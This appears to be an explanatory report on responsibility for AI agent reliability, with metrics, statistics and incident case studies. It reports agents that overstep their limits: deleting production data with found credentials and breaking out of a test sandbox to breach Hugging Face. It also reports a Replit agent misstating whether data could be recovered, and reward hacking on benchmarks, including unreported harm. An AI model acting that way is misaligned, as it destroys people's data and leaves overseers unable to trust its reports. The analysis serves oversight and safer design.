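# Who is responsible for making AI agents reliable: developers, adopters and policymakers

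## What is an AI agent, who stands behind it, and what makes it reliable?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that change things outside it. For example, an agent can look up a shop order, refund the customer and close the complaint, whereas a chatbot can only explain the refund policy. Companies now let agents edit records, make payments and run software with little supervision, and some of the resulting failures are costly. Several companies usually stand between the language model and the person who suffers the loss, and people still disagree about which of them should have prevented it and which should answer for it.

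The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an AI agent is and instead describes common features. Agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. Researchers who want to count agents need a more precise definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, required among other things that a system could make at least three tool calls on its own and could write to a computer as well as read from it.

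### Inside a refund agent

An online shop might use an agent that handles complaints and can issue refunds. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The program around the model combines the shop's standing instructions (refund damaged goods up to €100, within 30 days of delivery), a list of the available tools and the customer's message into one text. The model generates more text in response. If the output is an ordinary sentence, the program shows it to the customer. If it is a request to use the order-lookup tool, written in a fixed format, the program runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

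The cycle then repeats. The lookup shows a delivery nine days ago. The model's next output is a message requesting a photo from the customer, and the one after that calls the refund tool with an order number and an amount. The payment service moves the money and returns a confirmation, which also goes into the text. The run ends when the model produces a closing message or the program reaches its step limit.

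The model only produces text, which other software turns into an action, so the €100 limit can be put either in the model's instructions or in the refund tool's code. In the instructions, the limit is one influence among others on the output, and the model can misapply it, whereas a check in the code blocks every larger refund, whatever the model produces. The company that trained the model is usually not the one that chooses between these options.

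IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is what its tools and permissions allow it to do, such as only reading orders or also refunding them. Autonomy is how freely it can decide how to proceed, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. A refund agent can follow a rigid script and still have the power to empty an account, while an agent with read-only access may be free to choose its own steps. People may review every action, approve only critical ones such as large payments, or only check the results afterwards. Staufer and colleagues found that on platforms where businesses assemble their own agents, people set the triggers and limits by hand, but the finished agent often runs with nobody involved once an incoming email or a database change starts it.

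### Who controls what, and who can know what

Seven parties have some bearing on whether the lamp refund goes right.

| Party | In the refund example | What it controls | What it can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trains the language model | The model's general behaviour, including how well it follows instructions | Its own training and tests, but not the shop's policy or customers |
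| Agent developer | The software firm that builds the customer-service product | Tools, built-in instructions, limits in code, logging | How the product works, but not every use that shops will make of it |
| Adopter | The shop | Whether to use an agent, for which tasks, with what permissions and how much staff review | Its own policy and customers, but not the inner workings of the model |
| Infrastructure provider | The payment service and the cloud host | Which requests it accepts, and from whom | The transactions, but rarely the reasons for them |
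| User | The customer who complains | The request and the facts in it | The conversation, but usually not the tool calls |
| Third party | Another customer, whose order the agent cancels by mistake | Nothing | Often nothing until after the harm |
| Policymaker | Legislators and regulators | Legal duties, penalties and disclosure rules | What companies publish or must hand over |

The shop and the firm that sold it the agent each lack information that the other has. Staufer and colleagues give the example of Breeze, a product from the software company HubSpot that businesses use to build agents. HubSpot cannot anticipate every setting in which its customers will use an agent, and the customers cannot inspect the underlying model. The researchers warn of "accountability diffusion", in which no single entity bears clear responsibility. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related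 entries in the index, and for 66% of the entries on agents that automate business workflows. Companies may well run tests that they keep private, but a shop that chooses a product from its public documentation cannot see those tests either.

One company may hold several roles. OpenAI trains the model behind its ChatGPT Agent, builds the product and hosts the virtual computer on which it runs. A retailer that builds its own agent around a licensed model is both agent developer and adopter. A company that combines roles can see more of the system and has less room to blame others for failures, but few companies can also supply their own model. Almost every product in the index relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a change to one of those models affects many adopters at once.

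Infrastructure providers have something close to a veto over AI agents. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that US banks are blocking outside agents from customer accounts, even where customers have handed over their login details, while the banks explore controlled access. A bank can decline an agent's request without having any say over how anyone builds or instructs the agent.

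### OpenAI's 2023 white paper

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, was an early attempt to give each party a baseline of duties. Its main roles are the model developer, the "system deployer" and the user. The deployer here covers both the agent developer and the adopter, whereas laws often use the word for the adopter alone.

Shavit and colleagues' central example is a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The model developer could have made the system better at following the user's intention. The deployer could have required approval before any purchase, the user could have kept the authority to make purchases, and the airline could have required a human to confirm the booking. Because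 any of them could have prevented the loss, each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues propose that society agree on good practice in advance, so that after a harm people can identify who didn't follow it. Their seven candidate practices include testing an agent for its intended task, requiring approval for risky actions, keeping its activity visible and being able to shut it down.

The white paper does not settle how responsibility should be divided. It suggests that more may fall on the doctor when a hospital uses a diagnostic agent, and more on the company when the agent is a consumer health app. It does make the deployer or the user responsible for checking whether an agent suits its task, and adds that a model developer cannot yet guarantee a model's behaviour to the companies downstream. That allocation suits OpenAI, which develops models. It makes sense where the check depends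 on local knowledge, such as a shop's refund policy. It is much less convincing for faults that appear in every deployment, because the model developer could look for those once on everyone's behalf. Shavit and colleagues list which tests belong to the model developer as an unresolved question.

### Reliability, capability and attack

An AI agent's reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably it does its task, and how limited the damage is when it fails. This is different from capability, which is what the agent can do at its best or on average, and which developers usually report as a success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes these four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people, and turns them into formal metrics.

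Suppose two refund agents each handle 95% of requests correctly. One always fails on orders paid for with gift cards, so the shop can send those to its staff and trust the agent with the rest. The other fails on a random 5%, so the shop must either check everything or accept the losses. Their success rates are identical, but only the first agent is much use unattended. The success rate also doesn't measure how serious a failure is. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign and some are catastrophic. An average almost inevitably hides the catastrophic ones, because it counts wrongly asking a customer to wait for a human the same as refunding €4,000 for a €40 lamp.

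A highly capable agent can therefore be unreliable, and a less capable one can be very reliable within a narrow range of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, so an adopter who buys the more capable model may get less improvement than the headline score suggests.

Shavit and colleagues separate an agent's own failures from vulnerabilities and abuse, which involve what people do to it or with it. If the refund agent misreads a delivery date, that is a failure. If a customer hides text in an uploaded receipt that steers the model into approving a larger sum, the customer has exploited a vulnerability. If an employee uses the agent to send refunds to a friend, that is abuse. Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their measurements, so an agent can score well on their reliability measures and still be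 easy to hijack. The distinction matters less for prevention than for blame, where it matters because the culprit in an attack is outside the chain of companies. A cap in the refund tool's code stops the €4,000 payment whether the cause was a misread number or a forged receipt.

### Why long tasks are hard

If a task takes *n* steps that succeed independently, each with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A simple refund might take six steps, so an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete about 94% of refunds. The same agent would complete about 60% (0.99⁵⁰) of 50-step jobs, such as reconciling a week of returns with the warehouse's records, and just under half of 69-step jobs.

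Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% lifts the chance of completing the 50-step job from 60% to 95%, which is the best argument for expecting better models to solve much of the problem. But to complete the job 99% of the time, the agent could get only about one step in 5,000 wrong.

Real agents can notice and repair errors, so the calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. If an agent looks up the wrong order at step 6 but doesn't send the refund until step 30, a check at any point in between can catch the error before it does harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) includes a simple model of this process, with separate rates for errors occurring, the agent recovering and uncorrected errors becoming failures. In the model, survival over long runs depends mainly on the recovery rate. But in 2,518 recorded runs that the paper cites, agents that had gone wrong once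 often stayed wrong, and they seldom noticed the error themselves.

Researchers disagree about whether agents do better or worse than the formula predicts. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a constant failure rate per minute of human working time could explain the results then available, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. In 2026 Ord withdrew the idea and concluded that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) gives a reason for caution about that conclusion. Many runs on hard tasks fail early, so the runs that last are disproportionately those on tasks that suit the agent, and the pooled failure rate can fall even if no single run becomes safer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) instead reports a failure rate that rises during a run. It advises companies to measure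 success per step on their own tasks and plan for less than the formula predicts, which is sound advice for a shop whichever account is right.

Long runs also fail in different ways from short ones. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) examined more than 3,100 runs and traced a growing share of failures to bad planning of sub-tasks and to lost information. It concludes that better models alone are unlikely to fully solve these problems. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes one way information gets lost. To save space, an agent may summarise the earlier part of its text, keeping what seems useful for the task, and this can drop a rule that has not yet come up. The €100 limit can disappear like this if it exists only as a sentence in the instructions. The agent developer, who designs the product here, is responsible for storing the limit where summarising cannot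 remove it. The survey also suggests that long runs tend to either go well or go badly wrong, with no dependable way yet to predict which.

### Three senses of "responsible"

Suppose that over one weekend the agent refunds 300 orders that aren't eligible for refunds under the shop's policy. Asking who is responsible combines three questions.

The duty to prevent the failure falls on those who could have stopped it at reasonable cost, and several parties can share it. The agent developer could have put the policy into code, the shop could have required approval after the first 20 refunds, and the payment service could have paused an unusual run of payments. The duty to explain the failure means reconstructing what the agent did, with what authority and on what information, and telling the people affected. The explanation depends on records, and the company that holds them may have done nothing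 wrong. The duty to pay means bearing the loss or compensating whoever suffered it, and legal liability, contracts and insurance determine who must do so. The agent itself cannot owe any of these duties because it has no money and no legal standing.

Many arguments about agents switch from one sense of "responsible" to another. The shop chose to use the agent, which is a fair reason to make it pay its customers. But if the fault lay in a model the shop couldn't inspect, that choice is little reason to think the shop could have prevented the loss. The model misread the policy, which is a reason to ask its developer for a better model, but the developer may never have known that anyone had connected the model to a refund tool without a limit.

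The duties still affect one another. Shavit and colleagues write that a key goal of allocating accountability is to create incentives to reduce harm efficiently, which is a reason to make whoever could have prevented the failure most cheaply pay for it. They add that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. Where four companies could each have prevented the loss, adequate records are needed to establish which precaution was missing. Without them, the company that pays tends to be whichever one the injured person can find, often the shop.

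## When agents have failed, who could have prevented it?

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle records for car-rental firms. Four companies had some control over what the agent could do, and two of them published accounts that partly conflict. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI alone had trained the agents' models, built the agents and set them to work. Comparing the two incidents helps show how much dividing control among several companies contributes to such failures.

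### PocketOS

A day later, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a product that writes and runs code, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it hit a problem with its login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

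To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent sent Railway one request to delete the volume, which held the live customer data. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation, and the volume was gone nine seconds later.

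Railway stored the volume's ordinary backups in the volume itself, so they were lost too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment service kept billing them.

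Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway recovered the whole database. Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database* dates the recovery to two days after the deletion. Railway keeps off-site copies in case a data centre fails, whether or not a customer has set up backups, and Abdelwahab says the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Crane didn't know this at the time of writing, because more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible. The lasting harm was a weekend of disruption and a lot of repair work, mostly for small firms that had no say in PocketOS's choice of agent or cloud provider.

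Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", able to do anything, and that customers have asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope available. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway's process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

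Both can be largely right, because Railway's narrower tokens are limited in where they work, while Crane also wanted limits on what they can do. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for outside apps that act on a user's behalf. If PocketOS's domains belonged to its live services, a token restricted to the live environment might still have been able to delete the live database.

Crane's post cites Cursor's documentation, which describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop an agent from altering or destroying live systems, and its advice to customers, which stresses human approval for privileged operations. Crane calls this marketing and points out that a Cursor team member admitted in December 2025 to a critical bug in a mode meant to restrict what agents do. That is a fair reason to distrust Cursor's claims. But the post doesn't say whether PocketOS had the guardrails switched on,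 or whether they covered a request sent straight to Railway, so it doesn't show which part of Cursor's protection failed.

Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's "confession". When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed instead of checking, and listed the rules it said it had broken. This is weaker evidence than the on-the-record admission Crane takes it to be, because a language model asked for an explanation generates a plausible one, which may or may not match what led to the action. One of the listed rules forbade destructive commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a Git command, so the rule, read literally, didn't apply. Crane concludes that the token system and the provider's software have to enforce the limits, because written instructions only advise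 a model.

### What each party could have done

Anthropic, the model developer, could have trained the model more thoroughly to stop and report when its login details fail, and never to use credentials that it happens to find. Agents meet this situation in many companies' systems, so Anthropic could work on it once for all of them. Such training would make these failures less likely but would not rule them out. PocketOS could not have avoided the problem by buying a better model, since Crane was already paying for one described in the post as the best the industry sells.

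Cursor, the agent developer, could have held the deletion request until a person approved it. Anyone at PocketOS who read the request would have known that the task didn't require deleting anything. Cursor can't reasonably be expected to recognise every dangerous request to every cloud service, but it could require approval whenever an agent uses a credential that the user didn't supply for the task. Approval works only if the person reads the request, and people who approve hundreds of commands a day may not.

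PocketOS, the adopter, could have kept a nightly copy of its data with another provider. It would then have lost a day of bookings instead of three months' worth. That precaution required no knowledge of the model or the token. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, although Crane complains that the warning was buried. PocketOS also left a powerful token where the agent could read it, but it is less to blame for that, because Railway has admitted that the token's power was hard to see.

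Railway, the infrastructure provider, could have delayed the deletion. Its dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo the same action, and within days of the incident Railway extended the delay to requests from programs. Railway says in its defence that automated systems rely on it to carry out any request with a valid token. It can still do that with a delay, by accepting the request at once and erasing the data two days later.

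Railway's measure, a 48-hour delay on deletions, was probably the best of the four. It was cheap, Railway had already built most of it, and it works whether the request comes from Claude, another model, a faulty script or a tired employee. But it helps only with actions that a provider can postpone. If the agent had emailed every rental customer that their booking was cancelled, the delay would have made no difference. The car-rental firms could have done little except ask PocketOS where it kept its backups.

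### Replit and later deletions

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, whose product builds applications from plain-language requests. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried one and it worked, which is another reason not to trust an agent's account of its own failure without checking it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Replit could make that change alone because it both built the agent and hosted the data.

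In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that ten repair jobs went well. The eleventh involved a test folder with 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. While clearing out the folder, the agent followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes, which also ruined the project's stored file history. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup.

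They had a point about the backup, but it doesn't excuse the fault in the agent. The same deletion could happen to any customer with such pointers in a working folder, so Anthropic was responsible for testing for it.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, was luckier. On 4 November 2026 he asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that Baude recovered the files only because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them.

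All four agents were able to destroy data that nobody had asked them to delete. Written instructions to leave the live data alone did not stop the Replit agent or the one in the September case. Whether the loss was permanent depended on whether there was a copy the agent could not reach. PocketOS, Lemkin and Baude had one, although PocketOS did not know it, and the developer in September did not. An adopter can arrange such a copy without understanding anything about the model.

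### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face break-in began while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws by itself. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July 2026. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

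Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the damage described in OpenAI's technical report. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

All this effort gained the agents nothing. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. They already had a way to produce the answers, but their messages show that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them, which OpenAI's version did not do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks discussed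 on the message board came from those 198.

OpenAI filled nearly every role in this incident and had safeguards that it did not use. As model developer, it found that one training run had rewarded some agents for getting around restrictions, which may have made the behaviour more common. As agent developer, it had left out protections that it gives to paying customers, such as standing instructions and an automatic reviewer of risky actions. In a test that OpenAI devised afterwards, adding the ChatGPT product's instructions and surrounding software could reduce the propensity to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. As operator, it had not switched on the system that monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

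One can reasonably argue for weaker safeguards in such a test, because the evaluator wants to know the most that a model can do, and a model that refuses dangerous requests will look less capable than it is. The argument doesn't apply to monitoring, which can alert staff without restricting the model.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim is plausible, but it is made with hindsight. The company improved its monitor's ability to detect this kind of behaviour while investigating the incident, and the claim refers to the system deployed in August, not the one available in early July.

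An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission. Axios reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff traced it to the agents' activity but decided the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. It then resumed the tests. The people in charge of that response did not know what the other team had seen in May.

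The measure most likely to have prevented the break-in was therefore a pause in late June or early July, until somebody had worked out how the agents were communicating and getting online. That would have delayed OpenAI's testing by some days. After the break-in, the company paused training on its latest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold, at what it calls significant cost. It now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

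In the PocketOS case, information was divided among separate companies, whereas at OpenAI it was divided among teams that no contract or trade secret prevented from sharing it. The warnings still did not reach the people who could have acted on them. Because OpenAI filled every role, it could not claim that somebody else controlled the missing safeguard, and the question of who could have prevented the incident is much easier to answer. California sued OpenAI over the incident in November 2026.

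Hugging Face had security flaws that the agents exploited, and some of its users had left their login details exposed on the internet. Fixing either would have made the attack harder. But Hugging Face was not involved in the test or warned about it, and the flaws that mattered most were previously unknown. Its security team detected and stopped the activity on its systems, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*.

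METR's report is the best outside evidence on what the agents did, but it provides little evidence on who could have stopped them. Three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of agent runs. The records were so long that the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR's remit did not include OpenAI's handling of the incident or its planned fixes. The account of the missed warnings and the claim that better monitoring would have caught the agents therefore rest on OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate that investigation.

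### What incident reports cannot show

An adopter cannot learn from these reports how often agents fail. The developer in September had seen ten repair jobs succeed, but they were written about only because the eleventh went wrong. An agent that made one destructive deletion in every thousand runs would be unfit to touch live data, while a rate of one in ten million might compare well with human staff, who also delete databases by mistake. The published incidents are consistent with either rate, and a rise in their number could just mean that more people are using agents.

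Near misses are even harder to see. The improvised message board and the unauthorised internet access in May were near misses that the public learned of in August, because a break-in had followed. Published cases also contain many missing safeguards and few working ones, because there is usually no story to report when a delay or an approval step stops a deletion. They can show that a 48-hour delay would have spared PocketOS that weekend's disruption, but not how often such delays succeed or how much trouble they cause everyone else.

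Early versions of a story also tend to persist. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary that describes "significant data loss" and the deletion of all backups but doesn't mention that Railway recovered the data. Counting losses from such entries will overstate this one. The first-hand accounts are slanted too. Crane had already contacted lawyers when the post appeared, and Railway's reply also advertises its own agent tools.

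According to the news site The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. That would reveal more near misses, at least inside the companies that train the models. It would be less help to a firm like PocketOS, whose failures happen on its own systems. Even a complete log of failures wouldn't give a failure rate unless someone also counted the successful runs.

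## How is reliability measured, and how much testing is enough?

Testers can count successful runs as well as failures, whereas incident reports leave out the successes. These counts are useful only if testers measure the right things, and even a long series of tests can miss rare failures.

### Four dimensions in numbers

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measure reliability with twelve metrics. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The table gives a main formula for each of their four dimensions of reliability.

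| Dimension | What it measures | Main formula | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way | The average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed | The same broken lamp leads to the same decision every time |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with faults, new data formats and different wording | Success rate under changed conditions ÷ normal success rate, with a maximum of 1 | The agent still reads the delivery date after the database changes its date format |
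| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | 1 − the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure | The agent reports low confidence in the refunds it gets wrong |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity) | Wrong refunds are rare and small |

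Consistency also covers whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money each time. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately so that the average does not hide rare catastrophes.

The safety score alone can hide how often an agent breaks rules. It counts a minor violation as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard that accompanies the study, includes an agent that broke a rule in about 6% of its tasks, with an average severity of 0.53. Multiplying the two gives 0.03, so the agent's safety score is 0.97, which looks excellent. A shop would want to know that the agent broke a rule in about one task in 17, and which rules it broke.

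### Success once or success every time

Suppose two agents attempt the same five tasks many times. Agent A always solves four of them and never solves the fifth. Agent B solves each task in four runs out of five. Both succeed in 80% of their runs. For Agent A, *p* is either 1 or 0 for each task, so its outcome consistency, (2*p* − 1)², is 1. For Agent B, *p* is 0.8 for every task, so its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

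An agent that fails consistently scores as high on this metric as one that succeeds consistently. The least capable agent on the Princeton dashboard solved only 16.7% of its tasks but scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the 14 others. An adopter therefore needs to read the consistency score alongside the success rate.

Developers sometimes give an agent several tries at each task, and its score then depends heavily on how they count successes. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each try, it succeeds at least once in *k* tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ* and every time with probability *pᵏ*. Over five tries, Agent B succeeds at least once 99.97% of the time but succeeds all five times only 33% of the time. Agent A scores 80% on both measures.

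Counting one success in several tries makes sense if somebody can identify the successful attempt, as a programmer can with thorough tests for the code. It doesn't suit an agent that issues refunds, because a shop can't send five refunds and keep only the correct one. The shop also can't rely on the agent to choose the right attempt. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures and testing, cites an evaluation of ten agents in which extra attempts did not reliably help, partly because the agents couldn't tell which attempt had worked.

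### What the Princeton team found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. GAIA's 165 tasks involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. The 26 tasks from τ-bench simulate airline customer service, including refunds, cancellations and booking changes.

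Each model attempted every task five times under identical conditions. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's output. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences in the servers' calculations. In further runs, they gave tools a 20% chance of failing, changed the format of the data and reworded each task in five ways. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model checked the record for broken rules.

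Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. Four agents with success rates between 27.6% and 66.5% all scored 0.69, so success rate was a poor guide to their consistency. An agent would score about 0.69 if its five runs agreed on half the tasks and split four to one on the rest. The agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they chose than in the order they took them. Variation in the order matters to a company that has to audit the agents, but much less to a customer who is waiting for the result.

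Most agents coped well with broken tools and new data formats, but rewording the request caused more trouble. The worst agent lost about a quarter of its successes this way, while the best lost only 4%. A shop that tests an agent with its own neatly written sample complaints could therefore overestimate how well the agent will deal with real customers.

Calibration, the match between an agent's average confidence and its success rate, has improved in recent models. But many agents' confidence was still a poor guide to which of their results were wrong. The researchers paired each success with each failure and measured the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing would give 0.5, and the agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75. The most capable agent, with a success rate of 80%, scored 0.54. A shop whose staff reviewed only the cases in which that agent was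 least confident would catch few more mistakes than if they picked cases at random.

The newest models broke fewer rules in the airline tasks, but the most common violation in every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The lamp seller has to worry about the same mistake.

### Will better models solve the problem?

Measuring reliability separately from capability is useful as long as agents still fail, because agents with equal success rates can differ in whether anyone can predict their failures, as Agents A and B do. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would be reliable, since it would be consistent and could truthfully report complete confidence. But they argue that current agents are far from perfect, and that researchers keep designing harder tests as agents improve.

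The dashboard supports the objection more than that reply suggests. The four agents with the highest success rates also have the four highest reliability scores. Part of the link is arithmetic, because an agent that always reports 90% confidence becomes better calibrated just by succeeding more often, even if it gets no better at recognising its mistakes. Still, buying a more capable model seems a reasonable first step for an adopter who wants reliability.

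An adopter can't tell from a new model's higher success rate which weaknesses have been fixed, because the improvement is uneven. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors, but no more reliable on the GAIA benchmark. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run.

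The study has limits that matter to anyone buying an agent. It covers two kinds of work and uses only one set of surrounding software for each, so a commercial product built on the same model could do better or worse. A language model checked for broken rules, and it can make mistakes. Setting the randomness to zero may have made some agents look more consistent than they would be in use. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models.

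### Flawed tests and cheating agents

Some recorded failures are caused by errors in the test. For example, an agent that is confident and right will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. An audit by other researchers found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues relied on the remaining 26. Almost every agent looked safer and more predictable on these verified tasks than on the full set.

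GAIA had a different fault, which could make agents look better than they were. The agents had access to a folder containing the correct answers, and they often went straight to a website that hosted them. The Princeton team blocked access to both. In the same review, it found that the agents had failed every task with an Excel file because the test software lacked a component. Four readers had also spotted a mistake in the original consistency formula, which would have given Agent B a score of 0 instead of 0.36. The team published corrections for these errors. Since even a careful team made them, an adopter should assume that its own first test contains some too, and read a sample of both the passes and the failures before trusting the score.

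Looking up the answers is an example of reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on a task while defeating the task's purpose. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often 20 models do this across 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

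Faisal reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, down from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5. These figures are good evidence that newer models can be much more reliable in at least one respect. They don't show whether the improvement came from greater capability or from training aimed at reducing cheating.

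An adopter can use the tracker to rule out the worst models, but 25 scenarios are too few to choose among the best. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, and the top of that range is close to the 8.0% that Gray Swan measured for Gemini 4 Neon. The 0.8% rate also doesn't predict how often an agent would cheat when handling a shop's refunds, which may offer more or fewer chances to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios do.

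AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skills. It had not instructed any of the models to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models took shortcuts that the rules forbade, and when testers asked them about it afterwards, they said it was wrong less than half the time. Asking an agent whether it followed the rules therefore can't replace checking the record of what it did.

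The risk from cheating could grow even if the rate of cheating stayed constant. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models could cheat in ways that do more harm and are harder to detect.

### How many clean runs a claim needs

Suppose the shop tries its refund agent on *n* complaints and sees no failures. If the agent's true failure rate is *q*, the chance of this result is (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*, which is close to *e*^(−*qn*). That chance drops to 5% when *qn* is about 3, so an agent with a failure rate above 3/*n* would have less than a 5% chance of handling all *n* complaints without a failure. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

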